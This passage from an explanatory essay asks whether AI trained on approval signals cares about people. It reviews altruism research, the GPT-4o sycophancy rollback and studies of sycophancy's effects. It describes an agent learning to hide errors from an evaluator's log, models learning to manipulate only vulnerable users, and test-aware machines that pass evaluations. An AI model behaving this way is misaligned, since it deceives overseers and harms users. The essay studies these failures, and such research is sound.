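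This argument assumes a machine that values distant smiles as much as present ones, plans years ahead and knows that its makers would stop it. A system with the loose collection of tendencies that Turner expected would not reason this way. It might try something disturbing as soon as it could, which would at least give its makers a warning that they would not get from a good planner.

Good behaviour is some evidence of a machine's motives, since it rules out a machine that wants to insult people and can't hide it. But evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first, and a machine that seeks smiles is about as likely to tell a good joke as one that cares about people. Someone who thought the two motives equally probable before hearing a million jokes should still think so afterwards.

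### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

A system can also come to look better than it is without planning anything, if the people who evaluate it miss part of what it does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's choices between outputs. Earlier theoretical work had assumed that evaluators see everything. In practice, someone who gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up may never have seen the web pages it consulted. The model works like this:

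1. The system does something, and the full course of events has some true value to the evaluator.
2. The evaluator sees only part of it and forms a belief about the rest.
3. When comparing two courses of events, the evaluator tends to choose the one with the higher expected value according to that belief.
4. The training treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. With enough data, it favours whatever behaviour looks best to the evaluator.

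In the main example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log of what happened. The agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

Something similar could happen with smiles. A robot that looks after an elderly man might send his daughter a photograph every evening, which she uses to rate his day. She values a good day at 10 and a bad day at −5. If she thinks a smiling photograph means a good day 80% of the time, her estimate for a smiling day is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7. If she is suspicious and thinks the figure is only 20%, her estimate is −2.

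| What the robot does | True value | What the daughter sees | Estimate if she is trusting | Estimate if she is suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores him all day, then asks him to smile | −5 | A smile | 7 | −2 |
| Helps him with exercises for his bad knee | 8 | A tired face | 2 | 2 |
| Does the exercises but films everything, which costs him his nap | 5 | The whole day | 5 | 5 |

Doing the exercises without filming is best for him, but neither a trusting nor a suspicious daughter rewards this most. If she is trusting, the robot learns to ignore him. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the robot's behaviour looks better to the evaluator than the best behaviour would, and she overestimates its value by more. If she is suspicious, the robot learns to film everything. They call this *overjustification*, because the robot gives up real value so that the evaluator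 will underestimate its behaviour less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In the example, the robot switches from filming everything to ignoring him once the daughter believes that more than two-thirds of smiling photographs show good days.

Their central theorem covers cases where what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. Suppose one behaviour is ideal by the standard used in training but not in truth, and the reverse is true of another. The first must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second. The theorem does not establish how often this will happen or how much harm it will do.

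Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. By this definition, the robot could deceive the daughter without malice and without knowing what she believes. Lang and colleagues distinguish this from *deceptive alignment*, a hypothetical case in which an AI system convinces people that it shares their aims while it plans to take over.

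An evaluator who knew exactly how the system tends to behave would not be fooled. If the daughter knew that the robot always asks for a smile, she would ignore the photographs when rating it. But she would have to learn about this habit from something other than the photographs.

Building the evaluator's limited view into the training can help. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had gone wrong, and in three of them the agent learned the truly best behaviour. In the fourth, it still hid its errors. A successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had used the command that hides errors, so the agent could not learn from the evaluator's choices how much she minded the command. Likewise, if posed and natural smiles look the same to the daughter, the robot cannot learn from her ratings of the photographs how much worse she thinks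 the posed ones are.

### Three meanings of "selfish"

The robot that neglects the old man and asks for a smile seems selfish, but people could mean at least three things by this.

They could mean that the man's good is *only a means* to whatever the robot is after, such as its reward. The robot would help him while this served that goal and stop when something else served it better. This is a claim about how the robot's goals depend on one another. It assumes nothing about feelings, and people can test it by watching what the robot does when circumstances change.

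They could also mean that the robot *serves the company* that chose its reward. A company might count smiles because smiling customers renew their subscriptions. Another reader of *Magical Categories* thought people were far more likely to build early AIs to maximise the worth of the company that made them than to make anyone happy. In this case, any selfishness is in the people who run the company. The machine needs no feelings and may be doing exactly what they asked.

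Or they could mean that the robot has *interests of its own* and puts them first. This requires a much bigger assumption, that things can go well or badly for the robot itself. A hedonist would say that this requires feelings. A desire theorist might accept that a machine with real desires could have interests without feeling anything, but would still have to show that its goals amount to desires. Resisting being switched off does not show that a machine has interests. A smile-seeker would resist even if it had none, because it can get no smiles while it is off.

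The claim that help is only a means to something else is the most useful of the three for predicting what a machine will do. Philosophers and psychologists have long made the same claim about people.

### Whether people help in order to see relief

The psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent much of his career testing whether anyone helps for another person's sake. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) reviews this work and defines altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase another's welfare, and egoism as motivation whose ultimate goal is to increase one's own. An ultimate goal is something a person wants for its own sake. Altruism in this sense need not involve sacrifice. Hugging a sad friend may take little effort and make you feel better, and it is still altruistic if your ultimate goal was to comfort your friend.

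Batson hypothesised that empathy, meaning feelings such as sympathy and tenderness towards someone in need, produces altruism. In 1989, Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland proposed a rival explanation, the *empathic-joy hypothesis*, in which people who feel empathy help because they look forward to sharing the other person's happiness when the trouble is over. In their words, such a person "helps in order to be happy". On this view, people are rather like smile-seekers, because they help for the reward of seeing someone's relief.

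If the hypothesis is right, people who feel empathy should help more than others only when they expect to learn the effect of their help. Smith and his colleagues tested this by telling some participants that they would find out and others that they would not. Participants in the high-empathy group helped more in both cases, which contradicts the hypothesis. But a check on the experiment's set-up had failed, so the researchers regrouped the participants by how much more empathy than distress they reported. With this grouping, empathy made no difference to helping when participants expected no news, as the hypothesis predicts. Batson and Shaw doubt that the second measure was valid. They think the results slightly favour altruism, but say they have little confidence in this conclusion.

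Batson and his colleagues then reported three experiments of their own in *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991). The first was similar. Participants felt either low or high empathy for a young woman in need and had a chance to help her. Only some expected to hear whether she had improved. The results again fitted altruism and not empathic joy.

In the other two experiments, participants could not help. They chose between hearing a second interview with the woman in need and hearing an interview with someone else. Before choosing, they read that experts put the chance that her situation would have improved by the second interview at 20%, 50% or 80%. If participants were seeking shared joy, they should have chosen her most often at 80% and least often at 20%. The high-empathy participants showed no such trend, although they chose her more often overall than the low-empathy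 participants did. There was weak evidence of the trend among the low-empathy participants, so the prospect of good news may have mattered more to the people who cared less about her.

These experiments measure whether people choose an interview, rather than whether they help. Someone worried about a person may want news, good or bad, just to end the uncertainty. The results are therefore evidence against joy as the motive, but they don't rule out every other self-interested motive.

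Other experiments that Batson and Shaw review removed different benefits:

- *Escape from distress.* Participants watched someone who seemed to be suffering from electric shocks, and could offer to take the shocks instead. Some would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could stop. Being able to stop watching reduced helping among people who mainly felt distress, but not among those who mainly felt empathy.
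- *Other people's opinion.* In 1986 Fultz, Batson and others gave students a chance to help a lonely young woman. Some students believed that nobody would know if they refused. Those with high empathy still helped more than those with low empathy.
- *Credit for helping.* Some participants expected to save a person from shocks and then learned that they would not get the chance. If the threat to the person had also gone away by luck, those with high empathy felt about as good as if they had helped.

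Robert Cialdini and his colleagues disputed Batson's conclusion. They argued that empathy makes people sad, and that people then help others in order to cheer themselves up. Experiments on this idea have given conflicting results, and Batson and Shaw concede that they may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* traces part of the wider disagreement to the many meanings researchers give the word "altruism".

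Even if Smith and his colleagues were right about people, a smile-seeking machine would be more worrying than a person who helps for the joy of it. To share in someone's relief, you have to believe that they are relieved. A nurse who knows that a patient is smiling only because a doctor asked gets little joy from the smile. A machine that counts smiles can detect that a smile is posed and still count it.

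### The pleasure of being the one who gives

Economists have studied a different private benefit of helping. Suppose Ann cares only about the total a charity receives, and wants that total to be half of her income and other people's gifts combined. She has $40 and others have given $10, so she wants the charity to have $25 and gives $15. Now suppose the government first takes $5 from her and passes it to the charity. She has $35 and the charity has $15, which still adds up to $50, so she still wants the charity to have $25 and gives $10. Her gift falls by exactly the $5 that the government added, which economists call complete *crowd-out*.

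Studies of real donations found that people cut their gifts by much less than this. In response, James Andreoni suggested that donors also enjoy the act of giving, which he called a "warm glow" in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). Suppose that Ben gives only for the warm glow and always gives half his income. The same tax reduces his gift from $20 to $17.50, and only because he has less income. On Andreoni's account, most donors have both Ann's and Ben's motives.

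Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, tested how much people give out of altruism and how much for the warm glow. They paired each participant with a child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. Participants could pay for the Red Cross to buy the child books, and the only other money for these books came from the researchers. Crowd-out was 97% when the researchers gave little and 82% when they gave a lot. A mixture of motives predicts this drop, because once others have met most of the need, warm glow makes up more of the remaining reason to give. But the estimated weight on warm glow was, on average, less than a twentieth of the weight on altruism. About 9% of participants gave only for the warm glow. The rest were split roughly equally between pure altruists and people with both motives.

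Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues' result suggests that people can enjoy their own generosity and still care mostly about the person who benefits. They do not claim that people give to every charity for these reasons, and a child who has lost a home probably brings out more altruism than an opera house would.

A machine could acquire something like Ben's motive if it earned reward only for smiles that followed its own remarks. Suppose a lonely user phones an old friend and cheers up. Someone who wished the user well would be satisfied, and might have suggested the call. The machine earns no reward for that smile, and it might earn more in future by discouraging the user from phoning again.

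### Butler's reply

If everyone acts on their own desires, the difference between the well-wisher's motive and the smile-seeker's may seem not to matter. Each pursues its own goal, and training has rewarded both. People have made the same objection to human kindness for centuries, and the best-known reply is in the sermons that the English clergyman Joseph Butler published in 1726.

In *Upon the Love of Our Neighbour*, Butler agreed that a kind person acts on their own desire and enjoys satisfying it. But if that makes an action self-love, then every action is self-love, and we need new words for the obvious difference between someone who calmly works out what will be to their advantage and someone who rushes into certain ruin to save a friend. Both act on their own desires, but they desire different things.

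Butler reserved *self-love* for a general desire for one's own happiness. Hunger, ambition and friendship are desires for particular things outside oneself, and the pleasure comes from getting them. He argued that if we had no appetite for food, eating it would please us no more than swallowing a stone. This is slightly overstated, since a baby may enjoy its first taste of sugar without having wanted any. But his main point still holds, which is that enjoying what we get does not show that the enjoyment was what we wanted.

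The same is true of machines. As Turner argued, rewarding a model for helpful behaviour in training need not make it help for the sake of the reward, although the experiment on o3 suggests that it can.

Butler held that delight in another person's happiness and delight in another person's esteem are equally directed at something outside oneself. A smile is also outside the machine, so seeking smiles is no more self-love than seeking people's flourishing. The smile-seeking machine resembles a vain person who craves applause. Seeking a higher reward number is closer to self-love, but it is doubtful that even this counts unless a higher number is somehow good for the machine.

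People also use "selfish" for anyone who disregards the good of others, a use that Butler thought added something to the idea of self-love. The smile-seeker is selfish in this sense. It may have no interests to put ahead of yours, but it promotes your good only when doing so produces a smile. "Indifferent" is probably more accurate, and it avoids suggesting that the machine is someone who benefits.

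People who are indifferent to the good of others can still benefit them. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, Butler observed that people who care only about their reputation often do public good without intending it. He attributed this to Providence, and thought that nobody could satisfy a desire for esteem without contributing to the good of society, just as nobody can satisfy hunger without keeping themselves alive. Developers who reward a machine for smiles have to do what Butler credited to Providence, and make sure that it can get smiles only by doing good. This arrangement is unreliable even among people, since swindlers can win esteem and children can satisfy their hunger with sweets. It will be less reliable for a machine that has more ways to get smiles.

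### Telling a smile-seeker from a well-wisher

We often work out people's motives by seeing how they act when circumstances change. Batson and Shaw describe two colleagues, Suzie, who loves music, and Frank, who has money. One morning Suzie is unusually attentive to Frank, and he wonders if she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Over lunch she gets two tickets from her father, then walks coolly past Frank to invite John. Her friendliness that morning fitted both explanations, but her coolness once she could go without Frank suggests she had wanted the concert.

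In-Mind's *Altruism* explains that if a behaviour continues after it stops being the best way to reach a goal, we can rule out that goal as its motive. Butler similarly wrote that many actions in different circumstances prove "to a certainty" which motives they do not come from. He claimed only "the greatest probability" when identifying their actual motives.

"Certainty" is too strong for machines, because a chatbot that has told jokes throughout its training might keep telling them out of habit when no one can smile, without caring about anyone. A good test therefore needs situations in which a well-wisher would act differently from usual. The table gives four changes, each aimed at a different goal.

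| What changes | Goal under test | What a machine with only that goal does |
|---|---|---|
| The machine will never learn how the person reacted | Smiles that it can record | Stops helping |
| Someone else can cheer the person up just as well | Being the cause of the smile | Competes or gets in the way |
| The only useful help will make the person frown | Smiles | Withholds the help |
| Nobody can find out what the machine did | Its makers' trust | Stops behaving well |

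A well-wisher would keep helping in three of these situations, and would step aside when someone else could help just as well. No single test is enough, because a machine that wants people to smile whether or not it sees the smiles would keep telling jokes with its camera off, and so pass the test for recorded smiles. It would fail only when smiling conflicted with the person's good.

A planner is harder to catch, because a machine that recognises a test has good reason to pass it. Fultz and his colleagues could convince students that nobody would know if they refused to help, by having them learn of the woman's need and of the chance to help her from two seemingly unrelated sources. The most revealing test of a machine would also be the hardest to stage, since the machine would have to believe it could do something very harmful and get away with it.

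Failing such a test is therefore much stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be a smile-seeker or a well-wisher, an ordinary smile-seeker fails each test 30% of the time, and well-wishers always pass. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance that the machine is a smile-seeker from 50% to about 3%. But if one smile-seeker in ten is a planner that recognises every test, ten passes reduce that chance only to about 11%. Planners then account for about four-fifths of the remaining risk, and further tests of the same kind cannot reveal them.

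## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Companies already train chatbots partly on a surface sign. When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, the company can record the click as an *approval signal*, an immediate positive or negative reaction used to train or test the system. A thumbs-up plays roughly the same role for a chatbot as a smile does for Hibbard's machine. It is better evidence in one respect, because people click on purpose to rate the answer, whereas they smile for many reasons. But they usually click before they have acted on the answer or found out whether it was right, and most users never click.

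The main worry about training chatbots on user approval is *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts or the users' interests warrant.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 about 500 million people a week were using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. That month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

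OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and others involved the model's memory of past conversations. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

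An extra reward can do this without anyone changing the original one. Suppose a model can give a candid answer or a flattering one, and each answer gets one score out of ten from the original reward and another from the extra one.

| Answer | Primary reward | Approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

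The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once approval counts for more than a third of the total reward. Below that point, approval may help separate answers that the primary reward rates equally. OpenAI has not published its actual reward weights.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in its launch process measured it. The company released the new version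 because of the users' positive reactions, despite the testers' unease.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

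The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, which measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training makes a model sycophantic, this will show up as an improvement in a test of whether people like it. The testers' vague discomfort was the only independent evidence. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and will block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

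This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, written within a week, and it describes the diagnosis as an early assessment. OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy went away, so we can't tell how much of it that signal caused. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, gives the simpler explanation that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

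### What a model can learn from clicks

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models directly on feedback from simulated users, in settings that imitated practical uses of a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this brought better ratings.

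The experiment's most worrying result is that in simulations where only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. We should expect this when models are rewarded for approval, because a model that manipulated everybody would lose the approval of the 98% who saw through it. Targeting only the vulnerable users avoids that loss and would also be hard to catch. If a developer read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users, there would be a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them was vulnerable.

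The researchers decided how gullible their simulated users were, so the experiment cannot measure how many real people would reward manipulation. It does show that a model can learn to flatter or deceive without being told to, if doing so earns higher ratings. OpenAI's update was much less extreme because user feedback was one of several rewards. The resulting sycophancy was obvious enough for the company to notice within a weekend.

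### Thumbs-ups in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find out what real users reward. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to distort someone's picture of reality, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their own values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's colleagues are conspiring against them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message for the user to send unchanged. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and rated how serious each case was.

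Serious cases were rare. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076%, or about one in 1,300, showed the potential for severe distortion of reality. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation, and this was true of all three kinds. The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened:

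- *Users had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not theirs.* They gave far fewer thumbs-ups than average. Many of the users who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it at once, and some said they should have trusted their intuition.
- *Users had come to believe something false.* They gave more thumbs-ups than average. Most of those who had acted on such beliefs, for instance by ending a relationship, still held them.

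Approval therefore seems to reflect harms that users notice before clicking. It works badly when the harm is a false belief, because people who have been misled into believing in a conspiracy, for example, are likely to be grateful for what they see as help in uncovering it.

These comparisons are between different conversations, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who come for validation may simply give more thumbs-ups. The ratings also cover whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give them.

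Raw clicks may be a worse guide than the reward models that companies build from more careful judgements. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the best. Selecting from more answers barely changed the share of selected answers that were disempowering. This fits OpenAI's belief that its primary reward had been holding sycophancy back, but a reward model that neither favours nor penalises disempowerment offers little protection against a second reward that favours it.

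### Advice that people like

Experiments can test whether sycophancy changes what people think and do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common it was in 11 leading models. They counted how often a model explicitly endorsed what a user had done, leaving out answers that took no clear position. One test used 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum as the experiment with the emotion reward. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in all of them, but on average 51% of the models' answers stated that the poster was not. The models also endorsed 47% of the actions in 6,560 statements about potentially harmful behaviour, such as deceiving someone.

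The Decoder describes a case in which somebody asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on the effects of such answers. In one, 804 people read a written dilemma and imagined themselves as the person at fault. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave each person either a sycophantic AI or one that did not take their side, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the sycophantic AI.

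| Rating | Written dilemma | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Quality of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again, which is the dependence in the paper's title. The effects on judgement were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, which was the more realistic test. Even there, the researchers measured what people said they would do, not whether anyone apologised. In the final version, published in *Science* under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total and find that the 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more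 often than people did.

It is less clear which of the two AIs changed people's minds. In the written dilemmas, the AI that didn't flatter people told them they had been in the wrong, which might have made them readier to apologise than before. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that gave several perspectives and took no side. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. This experiment did not measure willingness to apologise, so the two results are compatible, but it suggests that some of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the benefits of honest criticism.

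This makes little difference to a company that trains on ratings, because people gave the higher rating to the AI that left them less willing to make up with the other person in the conflict, whichever AI had changed their willingness. The other person, who might have received an apology, does not rate the conversation.

Many people also choose sycophantic AI after trying the alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. The conversations lasted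 only three turns each, which may favour whichever chatbot makes the best first impression.

### How human company feels afterwards

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies, with 3,075 participants in all, on how sycophantic AI affects people's relationships. The choice experiment was the last. In the first, 228 people said what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem. They valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI. They found the sycophantic one no better at giving information, but better at giving emotional support and recognition, which people in the first study had preferred to get from someone close to them.

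In the third study, 592 people had a similar conversation and then imagined discussing the same problem with a particular friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them, a small difference of 0.18 standard deviations. They were also more inclined to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups had twelve conversations about personal matters with a chatbot, which was sycophantic, neutral or challenging depending on the group. A fourth group had no conversations. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to their chatbot as to friends and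 family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent no less time with other people.

One possible explanation is that people's standard for judging their friends had changed, rather than the friends themselves. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their chatbot. In the group with the sycophantic chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points, and people with smaller gaps tended to be less satisfied with human company. But the researchers did not manipulate the gap directly, so something else could explain the link.

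A fall of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. We also don't know whether the effect would grow or fade after three weeks. If it is real, though, thumbs-up ratings could not reveal it. Participants felt better after talking to the sycophantic AI than after talking to the others, and the fall appeared later, in conversations that didn't involve the chatbot.

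### Whether people end up better off

Cheng and Ibrahim measured judgement and relationships, but other researchers have asked more directly whether chatbots improve wellbeing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. More than 60% said they had followed the advice even when the problem was severe or the stakes were high.

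Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, by 0.09 on a combined score from ten questionnaires. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both take advice and start to feel better.

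In the experiment, advice on a serious problem did no more for people's wellbeing than a chat about gardening or football. This doesn't show that the advice was useless, because there was no comparison group that went without a conversation. The researchers found no sign of lasting harm. They had added a filter to remove dangerous advice, though it was rarely needed.

Following a chatbot's advice is also only a proxy for benefiting from it. A company that saw only that three-quarters of users took the advice might conclude that it was good. People do exercise some judgement. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people followed an AI's moral advice much less when the AI justified it badly. But well-argued advice can still fail to help.

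A longer trial tested chatbots that try to befriend their users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a language model's friendliness by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, multiplied by a number λ. At λ = −1 the model was cold and formal, and at λ = +1 it was extremely warm and claimed to have feelings and life experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five settings of λ, and participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

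In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the unfriendly ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings of the friendly versions fell and those of the unfriendly ones rose. People found both about equally helpful throughout. A developer who compared the versions after a single conversation, as companies usually do when they collect preferences, would have greatly overestimated how much people would like the friendly ones a month later.

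Meanwhile, attachment to the chatbots grew. People felt sadder at the end of conversations with the friendly versions, by about 6 points out of 100, and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet they felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which a person can want something without liking it. They classified 23% of participants as coming to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who had a friendly version instead of an unfriendly one, one additional person showed this pattern. The researchers measured wanting by sadness at saying goodbye, so the classification falls well short of a diagnosis of dependence.

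After four weeks, friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (a combined measure of loneliness and social connection). The estimated effects were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations. The trial had so many participants that it would probably have detected an average benefit or harm much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. It could have missed serious harm to a few vulnerable people, and four weeks may be too short for some effects to appear.

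The trials that measured wellbeing found none of the benefits that people's ratings might suggest, and no lasting harm on average. This failure is much milder than that of the drug in the worked example, and closer to that of the comedian whose smile count slightly overstated the benefit. Developers still have reason to doubt users' ratings, because a chatbot can become more likeable without doing its users any more good.

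### What can be said for approval

Approval often tracks quality. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a company that ignored its users' ratings would miss many wrong answers and misunderstood questions. Users may also have good reason to like chatbots' advice. In two studies with 210 participants, reported in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit overall, and thought it both more effective and warmer. So a chatbot is not always wrong when it disagrees with Reddit's verdict, as in Cheng and colleagues' measurements, since a forum that votes on who was at fault may be harsher than a good friend would be.

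Some people also say that validation itself helps them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit community for ChatGPT users. Many users complained about flattery. One who was starting a business tested the chatbot with deliberately bad ideas and found that it supported all of them. Another, with health anxiety, said that it supplied frightening statistics on request and made the anxiety worse. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often looked for affirming answers and valued them as emotional support. Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

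These users may be right about their own lives. If a lonely person feels understood every evening, a hedonist should count that as a benefit, and on a desire theory it matters that the person wants it. Comforting someone is also different from agreeing with them. After an argument, a chatbot can tell a user that anyone would be upset without saying that the other person was to blame. If the user was at fault, only blaming the other person would be sycophantic. It is unclear from the posts whether people benefited from the comfort, the agreement or both. The posts also come from people who chose to write about their experience, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' study grew attached to their chatbots without any measurable gain in emotional health.

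Users can object just as strongly when a company makes its chatbot less warm. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that people complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it turned cold, and they cite a news report about users who mourned GPT-4o when GPT-5 replaced it. This reaction is probably not just a symptom of dependence, since the experts in *When AI Gives Advice*, who had no attachment to either model, also preferred GPT-4o's advice to GPT-5's on every measure except sycophancy. OpenAI may have removed something valuable along with the flattery. But a company that restores a model because its users miss it is again relying on their approval, and Kirk and colleagues found that people can miss a chatbot more while enjoying it less. Anderson and colleagues would prefer that companies offer an optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing.

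### How sycophantic recent chatbots are

No single score measures how sycophantic a model is, because researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different things. Some test whether a model accepts a false statement, and others test whether it endorses a user's behaviour or echoes their politics. A model can do well on one test and badly on another. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I think I did something wrong", and a model that replies that they did nothing wrong. This reply would pass a test that counts agreement, because it contradicts the user, but it may be exactly what the user hoped to hear.

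All 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 endorsed users' behaviour far more often than people did. Developers have released many models since. The experts' comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests that a newer model can be less sycophantic, though people may like its advice somewhat less.

Chatbots also seem to be getting friendlier. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score answers from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how much they tried to build a relationship with the user. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as friendly as their own model at λ = 0.28. People in their trial found the chatbot most engaging, and became most attached to it, at λ = 0.5, so developers who follow users' ratings have reason to make their models even friendlier. A friendly chatbot can still disagree with its users, so friendliness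 is not the same as sycophancy, but training on users' ratings can encourage both.

Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports on a more recent experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, which appeared in October 2026. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or the ordinary version of a popular chatbot, with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those with the challenging one felt that they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more thoughtful replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, though Hall and Hart measured how people responded, not how often each chatbot agreed with them.

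## Well-meant help that people do not want

People who help others can go wrong in much the same way as a company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-ups. A helper acts on some idea of what would be good for another person, then looks for signs that it worked, usually that the person says thank you, keeps turning up or does as the helper suggests. But people say thank you out of politeness, and they can be sincerely wrong about what has helped them.

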